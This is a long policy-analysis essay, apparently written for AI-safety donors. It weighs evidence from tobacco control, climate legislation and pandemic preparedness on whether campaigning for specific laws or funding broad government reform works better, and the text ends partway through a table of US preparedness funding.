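*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that the treaty sped up the worldwide decline in smoking. The researchers collected figures on cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries, which account for over 95% of the world's consumption, and tested whether the trend changed after 2003. They also forecast each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. Ten years after the treaty, adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast,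 while adults in poorer countries smoked over 500 more.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that governments with little capacity signed the treaty but did not carry it out. Rising incomes in poorer countries also made cigarettes easier to afford, and tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. The researchers could not tell these causes apart.

Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion by studying the treaty's recommended measures instead of the treaty itself. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* summarises their results for 126 countries, where average smoking fell from 24.7% in 2005 to 22.2% in 2015. Each additional measure that a country adopted at the highest level was associated with a further drop of 0.94 percentage points, after adjustment for region, income and treaty membership.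 Both conclusions can be true if strong measures reduce smoking but many governments promised them without adopting them.

A newer study is more favorable to the treaty. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) compared smoking after ratification with each group of countries' earlier trend, covering 170 countries but not China. After ten years there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than the trend implied, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 47.6 million. In the 23 countries that also raised the tax share of the price by at least 10 percentage points, youth smoking rates improved about three times as fast as elsewhere, though those governments may have been more determined in other ways too.

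Paraje and colleagues also found the largest improvements in the poorest countries, while the decline in youth smoking slowed in rich ones. Hoffman and colleagues found nearly the opposite for cigarettes per adult. Young people may respond differently from long-term smokers. The poorest countries also had only 9 million of the 153 million young smokers in the study. Still, the result makes it harder to blame the treaty's failures mainly on poor countries' lack of capacity.

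### Whether better-run governments did better

Government quality seems to matter more for enforcing tobacco rules than for passing them. *What Factors Influence Smoking Prevalence and Smoke Free Policy Enactment* (Bogdanovica, McNeill and colleagues, 2011) compared the 27 countries then in the European Union. Countries with more corruption had smoke-free rules as strong as the others, but their workers were much more likely to be exposed to tobacco smoke on the job. The share of workers exposed ranged from 8% in Sweden to 60% in Greece. The link between corruption and exposure weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for each country's smoking rate.

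A worldwide comparison by Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, fits this pattern. They measured capacity with an index of state fragility and found that stronger states were more likely to require graphic health warnings. They found no clear link between state strength and high tobacco taxes, smoking bans or advertising bans. They counted laws and had no data on enforcement, so they could not have detected the gap that Bogdanovica's team found. They suggest that taxes lagged partly because finance ministries, which set them, are often closer to the industry than health ministries are.

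Feliu, Filippidis and colleagues (2021) found in *The association between tobacco control policy implementation and country-level socioeconomic factors* that richer European countries spent more on tobacco control but did not have stronger policies overall. They conclude that poorer governments can afford cheap measures such as taxes and smoking bans. Bosdriesz, Willemsen and colleagues (2014) found in *Tobacco control policy development in the European Union* that, in 11 European countries between 1996 and 2010, more effective governments had somewhat weaker tobacco policies. The relationship was positive only from 2001 to 2005, which they interpret as a phase when governments were adopting innovative policies. This exception is relevant because rules for frontier AI are also new, but it comes from few countries and few years.

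A rule can also fail because officials will not defy an industry. Bangladesh passed a law in 2013 requiring graphic warnings on the upper half of tobacco packs. Companies lobbied to delay the change and were still printing the warnings on the lower half in May 2022 (Shahriar, Hasan and colleagues, 2023, *Tobacco industry interference*). Uganda ratified the treaty but kept its tobacco tax at 35% of the price from 2017 to 2024, although the recommended level is 75% (Zakumumpa, Paina and colleagues, 2025, *Barriers to raising taxes on tobacco products in Uganda*). Better-trained officials might not have changed either outcome, because the obstacle was at least partly political.

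Adopting every recommended measure does not guarantee lasting success either. Türkiye became the first country to do so, in 2013, yet tobacco use rose by 6% among men and 47% among women between 2012 and 2016, according to surveys. In *Democracy, gender equality, advanced civil rights, economic welfare*, Elbek, Emecen and colleagues (2026) blame wider social and political conditions. They show that smoking fell more between 2010 and 2020 in countries with more democracy and less corruption. Their correlations do not adjust for wealth or education, so either could explain the difference.

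In the European data, a country that scored one point better on a ten-point corruption scale had a smoking rate about 1.6 percentage points lower. In Gravely's data, two more measures at the highest level went with a drop of about 1.9 points. These figures allow only a rough comparison of the two routes, because they are associations from different sets of countries. But a government can pass two measures within a few years, and few countries improve their corruption score by a whole point in that time. Campaigning for specific measures therefore looks like the quicker way to reduce smoking.

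New rules still reduced smoking more in well-prepared countries. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* cites a finding that daily smoking fell by 0.39 to 0.50 percentage points for each extra point of policy strength in countries that were well prepared at the start. Countries with little preparation and many smokers struggled to reduce smoking even as they added measures. This fits the earlier model of enactment and execution. The researchers measured preparation by how early a country had adopted tobacco measures, so the finding favours targeted capacity over general reform.

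### How far the lesson applies to AI

Like tobacco campaigners, AI campaigners face a rich industry and have made more progress in the states than in Congress. Both industries have had scientific disputes to exploit. Cigarette companies prolonged doubt by paying for research and publicity long after the evidence against smoking was strong. Much of the disagreement about AI is genuine because it concerns events that have not happened, so a report by eminent scientists may settle less than the Surgeon General's report on smoking did.

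Tobacco campaigners could count the deaths they wanted to prevent. *The impact of restricting US cigarette sales to state-controlled outlets* estimates that smoking kills about 13,000 people a year in Virginia alone. Figures like that persuaded voters, and hospital bills gave states grounds to sue. Nobody can produce a yearly death toll for AI catastrophic risk. Tobacco campaigners could also lose for 20 years, learn from each defeat and try again, though many people died in the meantime, whereas an AI disaster might happen before campaigners can make a second attempt.

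The argument that smoking harms other people may transfer well to AI safety. Willemsen, Kiselinova and colleagues (2012) found in *Concern about passive smoking and tobacco control policies in European countries* that European Union countries where more smokers worried about harming others had stronger tobacco policies. That correlation depends on Britain and Ireland, but research that Philip Morris commissioned in 1998 also found a strong link between worry about passive smoking and demand for restrictions. An engineered pandemic would kill people who had never used an AI model, so campaigners can make the same appeal on their behalf.

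Tobacco policy's local rules are harder to copy for AI. A city that bans smoking in restaurants protects its own diners, and a state that raises the cigarette tax reduces smoking among its own residents. But a city that banned a chatbot would not protect anyone from a pathogen that someone designed with it elsewhere. AI campaigners therefore have fewer useful places to start, though one win can have much wider effects, because California can regulate several of the leading developers directly.

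AI rules will also be harder to enforce than tobacco rules. Any diner can see a lit cigarette and complain, and a tax office can count packs, but only specialists with access to a developer's records can tell whether it tested a model properly. If corruption and weak administration left so many European workers breathing smoke under rules that were easy to check, an AI law without expert staff will probably do worse. Donors who follow the tobacco campaigners' example should therefore budget more for technical enforcement than those campaigners needed.

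## Testing the choice against climate policy

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost itself but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, including people not yet born. A smoking ban is easier to defend because it protects the country's own voters. In this respect AI safety resembles climate policy more than tobacco policy. Climate is also where researchers have done the most to test whether a government's design determines how it handles a distant danger. By 1992 every rich democracy had signed the same United Nations convention and accepted the same goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but their policies soon diverged widely.

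### Voting systems and bargains with industry

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, traced part of the divergence to two institutions. He reached the same main conclusions in his 2022 article.

One institution is the voting system. Climate policy makes voters pay now for a benefit that comes later, so politicians are more willing to adopt it when losing a few votes will not remove them from office. Under proportional representation, a party that loses a few votes loses few seats, and coalition partners share the blame. The other is *concertation*, in which employers' associations and trade unions routinely take part in making policy. It gives ministers a way to compensate the industries that would lose, which makes those industries less likely to campaign against the policy in public.

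To measure how much each country had done on climate, Finnegan used estimates of how far government policy raised the price of carbon-based energy above the world market price. The estimates covered 18 rich democracies from 1995 to 2009. The average gap was $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. It was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, so policy there subsidised fossil energy on balance.

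Countries with more concertation had larger gaps. Finnegan scored concertation from 0 to 2 and adjusted for EU membership, constitutional obstacles to legislation, the governing parties' green leanings, fossil fuel production and economic growth. An extra point was associated with a gap about $140 larger in comparisons between countries, and about $46 larger in comparisons within the same country over time. (These figures assume that his coefficients are in thousands of dollars, as their size implies.) Countries with more proportional elections also had larger gaps. The two institutions seemed to reinforce each other, because concertation had its largest effect where elections were most proportional.

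Households paid for most of this. Danish consumers paid about $1,000 more per tonne of oil equivalent than Danish producers did. Sweden charged industry a lower carbon tax than households for years and equalised the rates only in 2018. Governments that bargained with industry won its consent with exemptions and raised its costs later.

The evidence has several weak points. The study covers only eighteen countries, and the level of concertation changed in just nine of them. Finnegan could compare voting systems only between countries, so any other difference between, say, Denmark and the United States might explain the result. His measure also counts fuel taxes that finance ministries imposed to raise money, and it misses the voluntary agreements that several governments made with industry.

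The argument about voting applies poorly to AI. Finnegan argues that proportional representation helps by letting politicians impose costs on voters, but AI companies would bear most of the cost of safety rules. The argument about bargaining applies better. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on emissions from power plants, it received 1,762 comments from companies and organisations, and the utilities had no common position. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a government could bargain with them without first creating Danish-style employers' associations. The draft Great American AI Act proposed such a bargain, offering companies relief from state laws in return for audits.

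### Democracy and corruption

Povitkina (2018), in *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, used a much larger sample of 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. She compared carbon dioxide emissions per person with expert ratings of democracy and corruption, adjusting for factors including income, exports, oil production, urbanisation and latitude.

Countries that were more democratic emitted less, but only if they had little corruption. On a scale where 10 means no corruption, democracy's benefit was clear only above a score of about 6, roughly Slovakia's level, and only about a third of her sample scored higher. Her coefficients imply that, among countries scoring 9, each extra point of democracy on a ten-point scale went with emissions about 14% lower. Among countries scoring 3, an extra point made no reliable difference.

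Povitkina illustrates the reason with Brazil and Germany, two democracies that both adopted climate policies. Brazil has officially protected its forests since 1993, but local officials have taken bribes to let people clear them. Germany enforced its emission standards and cut its emissions by 27% between 1990 and 2015. The comparison slightly overstates what German institutions achieved, because some of the cut came from the collapse of East German industry.

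One of her results should worry advocates of general reform. When a country became less corrupt than its own average, its emissions per person tended to rise the next year, by about 4% for each point. She suggests this is because corruption holds back industry in poorer countries, so reducing it lets them grow and burn more fuel. Better government helped countries reach the goal they already had, which was usually to get richer. Vaintrob raised this problem of competence without good aims, and it could also arise in an AI ministry whose main goal is to attract data centres.

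### What individual laws achieved

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, tested the effect of laws instead of institutions. They collected 1,092 laws and government orders on cutting emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, and compared each country's emissions per unit of economic output before and after it adopted them. Comparing a country with itself removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as its geography or political culture.

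During its first three years, a new climate law kept a country's annual carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output 0.78% lower than they would otherwise have been, and 1.79% lower after that. Each law's effect was small, but by 2016 the laws together had lowered annual global emissions by about 5.9 billion tonnes, more than the United States emitted that year.

Acts of parliament accounted for most of the reduction. An act cut emissions per unit of output by about 2.5% in the long run. Executive orders made up about 60% of the database but had no clear effect, and some were little more than statements of intent. Campaigners for AI rules were similarly disappointed when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

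Eskander and Fankhauser also estimated that, in the long run, a climate law cut emissions per unit of output by 2.43% in the country with the strongest rule of law in their sample and by 0.27% in the country with the weakest. This ninefold difference follows largely from their calculation. They multiplied each law by the country's rule-of-law score, and so assumed that laws achieve less where the score is low. That version explained the changes in emissions no better than a simpler one that gave every law the same weight, so the difference is weaker evidence for general reform than it first appears. It is plausible that climate laws work better where the rule of law is stronger, and Povitkina's findings point the same way, but the data do not establish how large the difference is.

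In their simpler version, a rise of 0.1 in the rule of law, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with emissions per unit of output about 6% lower, roughly the reduction expected from three or four established laws. Few countries improve their rule of law that much in a decade, whereas the average country had already adopted five or six laws on cutting emissions. As with tobacco, passing specific measures brought faster progress, though general reform offered the larger potential gain.

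The average effect of climate laws is a poor guide to what a good law can do. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) used a statistical method to find sudden falls in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, relative to similar countries, without using any information about when governments had acted. They then checked each fall against a list of about 1,500 policies that governments had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

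The method found only 69 large falls, which averaged 19.4%. For 63 of them, a government had introduced or tightened at least one policy within about two years. This match is limited evidence that the policies caused the falls, because 1,500 policies spread over four sectors in 41 countries is about nine for each sector in each country over 25 years, so most five-year periods would contain one by chance. The timing is stronger evidence in particular cases, such as British power stations, whose emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016 after the government had set a minimum price on carbon, supported renewable energy and announced the end of coal power.

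About 70% of the matched falls in emissions followed two or more policies. In the buildings sector, for example, bans and phase-outs coincided with falls of about 32% when governments combined them with other measures and 13% when they did not. Taxes were the main exception and worked about as well alone. Most of the 1,500 policies preceded no large fall, so getting a law passed does not necessarily achieve much. The law's content matters at least as much as its passage, as the weakened AI transparency laws in California and New York also illustrate.

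### The bill that failed in 2010

The United States came close to a national limit on carbon emissions in 2009. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it that June by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a climate bill because no version could get near the 60 votes it needed.

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, describes how the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of that money. Traders had been betting on whether the bill would pass, so Meng and Rode looked at how each company's share price moved when the odds changed. The price movements showed which companies investors expected to gain from the bill and which they expected to lose. Meng and Rode then compared how well each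 group's lobbying had worked.

UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports that lobbying by the expected losers was more effective. In total, lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, which the researchers valued at $60 billion in expected climate damage. The estimated effect is larger than Baumgartner's work on lobbying would suggest, but by the same estimate the bill had a 45% chance of failing even without corporate lobbying.

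The same figures strongly support advocacy. If 13 percentage points were worth $60 billion, one point was worth about $4.6 billion, so a campaign that spent $100 million to raise the bill's chances by one point would have been an excellent investment. Meng also thinks the drafters could have reduced the opposition by giving more of the free permits to the companies that stood to lose, a small version of the compensation Finnegan found in Scandinavia.

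In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the sociologist Theda Skocpol blames the campaign's strategy. She describes how the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of company heads and large environmental groups, negotiated a detailed plan in private and expected moderate Republicans to supply the missing votes. Republicans who had once backed similar bills, including John McCain, withdrew their support as conservative activists turned against the idea, and the coalition had no broad movement to push back. Health reformers, who had built a wider network of supporters, succeeded in the same Congress.

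Skocpol's comparison is useful but rests on two cases, and health reform offered millions of people insurance while the climate bill would have made their energy more expensive. She also recognises that the bill's failure was unsurprising given the 60-vote rule and the Democrats from coal and oil states. A lower threshold might have helped more than a better campaign. Her advice still bears on a current dispute, since it conflicts with Leicht's criticism of AI safety groups for tying themselves to unions and child safety campaigners. On Skocpol's account, a group with no such allies has nothing to fall back on when a compromise collapses.

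### A law that needed power lines

In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes. They avoided the 60-vote threshold by using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and they replaced the unpopular cap with tax credits for clean energy and electric cars.

Most of the expected benefit depended on new wind and solar farms, which need power lines. Jenkins, Farbes and colleagues (2022), in *Electricity Transmission is Key to Unlock the Full Potential*, modelled the effect of building those lines too slowly. With enough lines, the law would cut annual US emissions by about a billion tonnes by 2030. That required the grid to grow by about 2.3% a year, but it had been growing by about 1%.

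At 1% a year, the country would lose more than 80% of the benefit, and at 1.5% it would lose about a quarter. In the slowest case, the United States would burn over 110 million tons more coal in 2030 than if Congress had never passed the law, because old power stations would have to supply the new electric cars and heat pumps.

The REPEAT Project's *Climate Progress and the 117th Congress* (2023) later revised these assumptions. Utility Dive reports that the estimated loss from slow grid growth fell from 80% of the emissions reductions to about half. Both figures are estimates from models that assume companies choose the cheapest options, and a change of 30 points within a year shows how uncertain they are. Even the lower estimate means that slow execution could have lost half of the reductions expected from a major legislative victory.

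The obstacles were ordinary government processes. Planning, choosing routes, getting permits and deciding who pays can each hold up a transmission line for years, especially one that crosses several states. The federal energy regulator finished new planning rules only in May 2024, 21 months after the law passed. That October, the Department of Energy's *Transmission Impact Assessment* (2024) estimated that removing some bottlenecks would save electricity consumers $320 billion by 2050.

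This is the earlier model of enactment and execution at work. In the 2022 figures, raising grid growth from 1% to 1.5% a year would have saved about 600 million tonnes in 2030, more than half of what the law itself could achieve. Before the law passed, with fewer wind and solar farms waiting for a connection, the same reform would probably have done much less. It was also a narrow reform that needed neither a better civil service nor a different voting system. (It would have sped up data centres too, which matters to a donor who worries about AI.)

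In July 2025, after Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress, they used the same budget procedure to repeal much of the law. The credits for electric cars ended that September, and wind and solar projects that had not begun by July 2026 qualify only if they are finished by the end of 2027. Supporters had hoped that the law's spending would win it defenders, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to spare some of the credits. But only two House Republicans voted against the final repeal.

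Finnegan's theory predicts reversals like this one in countries where two parties compete for sole control. He notes that the United States created a tax credit for wind power in 1992, then let it expire and renewed it six times, with a boom and a bust in construction each time. An AI law that passes with one party's votes would carry the same risk.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain also has two-party politics and winner-takes-all elections, but in 2008 it passed one of the most durable climate laws, the Climate Change Act. The environmental group Friends of the Earth began campaigning for the law in 2005. Labour and the Conservatives competed to look greener between 2006 and 2008, and only a handful of MPs voted against the act.

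The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 sets a long-term target and requires Parliament to limit emissions for each five-year period about 12 years in advance. Ministers therefore commit their successors to most of the cost, which makes the decision easier. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, whose independent experts recommend each limit and report on progress every year. Ministers must reply to these reports, and they can reject the committee's advice if they explain why. Parliament set the first six limits at the level the committee recommended. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the limits fell short of what the Act requires.

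It is hard to say how many tonnes of emissions the committee prevented. climatechange.ie's *G7 climate laws ‘cut emissions by 1.3bn tonnes in 2019’* applies Eskander and Fankhauser's method to the seven largest rich democracies and finds that most of the cuts from climate laws came after 2009, when the British Act and a package of EU laws were in force. But the method cannot separate the effects of individual laws, and emissions from British power stations fell sharply after other measures introduced a carbon price and a coal phase-out.

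The committee's survival is easier to establish. It has survived changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024, while Israel and Hungary abolished their representatives for future generations within a few years of creating them. It can embarrass a government but cannot veto anything, and climate policy has a campaigning movement behind it, unlike the interests of future people in general. Its position is still not secure, because the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act, so the cross-party agreement behind it has ended.

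The British case matters for the choice between routes because single-issue campaigners created a permanent institution. The AI Security Institute was not set up by statute, and Prime Minister Burnham could have ignored its directors' warning. A law like the Climate Change Act would have required him to respond to it.

### Wealth, fuel and good government

Countries with good institutions also differ from others in ways that affect emissions. Those with proportional elections and strong concertation are mostly rich northern European states, several of which have little coal or oil to protect. Sweden already got most of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear power when it introduced its carbon tax in 1991, so the tax cost it less than it would have cost Australia. Australia, Canada and the United States have winner-takes-all elections and weak concertation, and are also major fossil fuel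 producers. Finnegan adjusted for fuel production, but with only 18 countries no adjustment can fully separate the effect of institutions from the effect of these other differences.

The evidence on specific laws is less exposed to this problem because Eskander and Fankhauser followed each country over time. But governments tend to pass climate laws when voters are worried and clean energy is getting cheaper, and both would reduce emissions even without a law. Some of the 1.79% that Eskander and Fankhauser attribute to a law may therefore be due to these conditions.

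None of these studies covers a reform that a funder could have paid for. Povitkina and Finnegan mostly compared countries whose institutions took generations to form. A country that adopted Danish voting rules would not also acquire Danish employers' associations or Danish trust in government. Their results are evidence that good institutions help, but not that a grant can produce them soon enough to matter for AI.

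The American failures are more useful to a funder because reformers could have worked on the specific obstacles behind them, a 60-vote threshold in 2010 and slow approval of power lines after 2022. The second became obvious only when engineers examined what the law would need. Someone drafting an AI bill can examine its needs before it passes by asking which agency will receive the safety reports, how many qualified people it employs, and how long it would wait for clearance to question the companies.

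## Testing the choice against pandemic policy

A severe pandemic resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than smoking or climate change does. It is rare, it can kill millions of people within a year or two, and scientists had warned of one for decades before COVID-19. Many governments had prepared by writing plans, stockpiling drugs and equipping laboratories. Researchers have since compared those preparations with how many people fell ill and died.

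### Did well-prepared countries do better?

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, 45 days before the first suspected case of COVID-19. It scores 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international cooperation and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, infrastructure and inequality. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but by June 2020 both were among the world's biggest failures in handling the pandemic, according to Time.

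In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tested such scores against COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated infections per person and deaths per infection in each country, correcting for unreported deaths. After adjusting for background conditions such as income, altitude and the age of the population, they checked whether any of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government or society predicted the remaining differences between countries.

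Preparedness scores predicted neither infections nor deaths per infection. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, had low scores but did well on both outcomes. Government effectiveness and democracy had no clear link with either outcome. Trust and low corruption predicted fewer infections, but not fewer deaths per infection. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government for 7.4%.

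If these links are causal, infections worldwide would have been about 40% lower if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, and about 13% lower if they had trusted their governments at least as much as Danes trust theirs. Behaviour probably explains part of these links. Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption vaccinated more people. But countries where people distrust one another also tend to be unequal and corrupt, so the data cannot show which of these a reformer should try to change.

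Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion using data from 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of the disease at the American rate. Well-prepared countries had slightly more excess deaths per person before this adjustment for age, because they tend to have older populations, but clearly fewer after it.

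Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower, roughly an eighth of the world average of 1.79. Government effectiveness had the strongest simple correlation with deaths of any factor Ledesma's team tested.

### Why the studies disagree

Ledesma's team disagreed with early comparisons because it adjusted for age and unreported deaths, while most of those comparisons used official death counts. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries kept fuller records, which makes them look worse in a raw comparison. The early comparisons also stopped too soon. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the larger EU countries, higher scores went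 with higher death rates early in the pandemic and lower ones by July 2021.

None of this explains the conflict with Bollyky's team, which also adjusted for age and under-reporting and used death data from the same research institute. Part of the explanation may be that the two teams measured different outcomes. For example, if good preparation cut both infections and deaths per infection by 10%, deaths per person would fall by 19%, which is easier to detect than either 10% drop.

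The two teams also handled income differently. Bollyky's team removed the effect of income from the outcomes before testing the preparedness scores, while Ledesma's team put income and the scores into the same calculation. Rich countries tend to score higher, so removing income first attributes to income some of the benefit that may come from preparedness. The Lancet study by Bollyky's team therefore probably understates the link between preparedness and outcomes.

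Ledesma's result has other weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the institute's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. Few countries in Africa and parts of Asia record deaths reliably, so all three sets of estimates depend on statistical models there. The institute's figures for low-scoring countries are generally two to three times WHO's. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, though they published the unfavourable comparison themselves.

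In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the modelling by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They concluded that the index mostly reflects a country's wider capacity, which differs greatly between rich and poorer countries.

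Specific preparations probably saved some lives, but the data cannot show how many. General conditions predicted outcomes at least as well as those preparations did. In Ledesma's study, the risk environment was the only category that predicted fewer deaths whichever estimates the researchers used. In Bollyky's, the useful predictors were trust and corruption. This evidence supports general reform better than the tobacco or climate evidence did, although the two teams disagree about government effectiveness, the measure closest to what civil service reformers hope to improve.

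The result on trust applies less well to AI. A government fighting a virus needs millions of people to stay at home and accept a vaccine, whereas a government regulating frontier AI needs a handful of companies to obey its rules. Public trust would matter much more if somebody released a pathogen designed with an AI model.

### Laboratories that nobody used in time

The United States had the highest score on the index but ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on Ledesma's measure of deaths. It ranked 30th among those countries for risk environment. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) argue in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* that the country had the means to respond well but failed to use them.

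Testing is the clearest case. The country had a large network of good laboratories, but the Centers for Disease Control sent out its first test kits in February 2020 with a faulty component. Until the end of that month, federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests without emergency authorisation. Meanwhile, the virus spread undetected. Earlier state cuts had also eliminated more than 55,000 jobs at local health departments. During the arguments over school closures, the federal government had no national record of which schools were closed.

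In *What Happened in the USA?*, Caudill-Slosberg quotes a description of the failure as "a crisis of competence" rather than one of science or money. That supports reforming ordinary government, since more laboratory funding would not have helped while officials were holding the laboratories back. But the testing delay came from one rule and one faulty kit, and a reformer could have fixed the rule in advance without improving the civil service in general.

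Politics also did harm that no change in procedure would have prevented. At first, members of both parties supported the health agencies' handling of the pandemic, but support and compliance with health advice then fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats. Nuzzo and Ledesma want a bipartisan inquiry like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the public record does not show why officials acted as they did. Senators proposed such an inquiry in 2022, but negotiators dropped it from the final law.

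### Bird flu and the vaccine agency

The government failed at testing but succeeded at vaccines, largely because it had prepared for a different disease, influenza. By November 2005 a strain of bird flu had killed about 60 people, all in South-East Asia. President George W. Bush, who had read a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic that summer, asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another. Congress provided about $6.1 billion within eight months. The government used it to stockpile antiviral drugs and to pay companies to develop faster ways of making flu vaccine. In 2006 it issued a detailed plan that assigned hundreds of tasks to federal departments.

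That December Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). It exists because companies have little reason to finish developing a vaccine for a disease that may never spread. An earlier programme had promised to buy finished products, but small companies could run out of money before they had anything to sell. BARDA pays for the expensive later stages, including large trials and factories, as the work proceeds.

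Outside campaigners deserve only part of the credit. Scientists had been warning about influenza for years, but the plan came from inside the White House, and a Republican senator, Richard Burr, led the work on BARDA. It also helped that Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the administration over its readiness for disasters.

The first test, swine flu in 2009, was disappointing. The stockpiled drugs were ready, but most of the new vaccine reached Americans after the autumn wave had peaked. BARDA kept working with manufacturers, and by early 2020 regulators had approved more than 50 products it had supported.

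In spring 2020, before President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed in May, BARDA signed vaccine contracts with Johnson & Johnson and with Moderna, which it had already funded to work on a Zika vaccine. Warp Speed combined BARDA's contracting staff with military planners and spent about $18 billion that year. Companies normally build a factory only after their trials succeed. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, accepting that it might waste money on a failed vaccine in order to get a successful one months sooner. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

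Researchers writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 3.2 million American deaths in just under two years, a crude average of about 32,000 a week. If having BARDA in place brought the vaccines forward by even one week, the benefit was worth many times its modest budget.

BARDA deserves only part of the credit for how quickly COVID vaccines arrived. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, refused federal money for research and accepted only an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. Government scientists had also spent years studying related viruses. And BARDA was paying companies to make a product they already wanted to sell, whereas AI developers have less reason to welcome a testing body.

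Warp Speed was much weaker at the final step, vaccinating people. Officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached fewer than 3 million. State and local health departments, some of which had lost staff, were responsible for giving the injections. The United States later had the lowest vaccination rate among comparable countries, according to Caudill-Slosberg, and distrust is a likely reason. An expert agency produced the vaccine in record time, but vaccinating people depended on local administration and public trust, which general reformers try to improve.

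BARDA also remains exposed to politics. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 of its projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer had made.

### Advocacy after COVID-19

Campaigners for pandemic preparedness expected COVID-19 to bring far more money than bird flu had. In March 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion over four years. That September it published a $65 billion plan covering seven to ten years, which Congress did not fund. The plan's goals included designing, testing and approving a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

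A participant in a later EA Forum debate argued that the $30 billion was lost because supporters of preparedness had the connections to get it onto the agenda but not the strength to protect it from competing interests. They had done little to build grassroots support, and the White House did not press congressional leaders hard enough. The money had to compete with child care and clean energy in a single bill, and politicians had little to fear from dropping it because voters seldom reward prevention.

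The campaigners had also relied heavily on one donor. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, and a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on preventing pandemics. Flynn lost his primary in May 2022, and Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. Both failures are relevant to AI campaigns, which also get much of their money from a few rich donors.

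The campaign had some success. Congress raised BARDA's ordinary budget, and in 2023 the administration moved $5 billion of leftover COVID-19 money into better vaccines. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Burr wrote with the Democrat Patty Murray. It created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the departments that would have to respond to a pandemic.

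The White House's pandemic preparedness office had 15 employees in 2024 and has two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that summer departures had left the White House with no senior official for pandemic preparedness or biodefence. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed requests for records of the administration's pandemic planning. Two months later the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged the president to restore what had been lost.

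Campaigners won a law creating a permanent office, but the law could not make a president staff it. A statute for the American AI testing centre would have the same limit. BARDA lasted longer partly because it had its own budget and companies wanted its contracts.

The three largest American efforts of the past two decades followed a similar course:

| Trigger | Request to Congress | What Congress provided | What happened later |
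|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | About $6.1 billion, and BARDA | BARDA helped to pay for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | $6.2 billion | About $5.4 billion | The White House set up a global health security unit, then dissolved it in 2018 |
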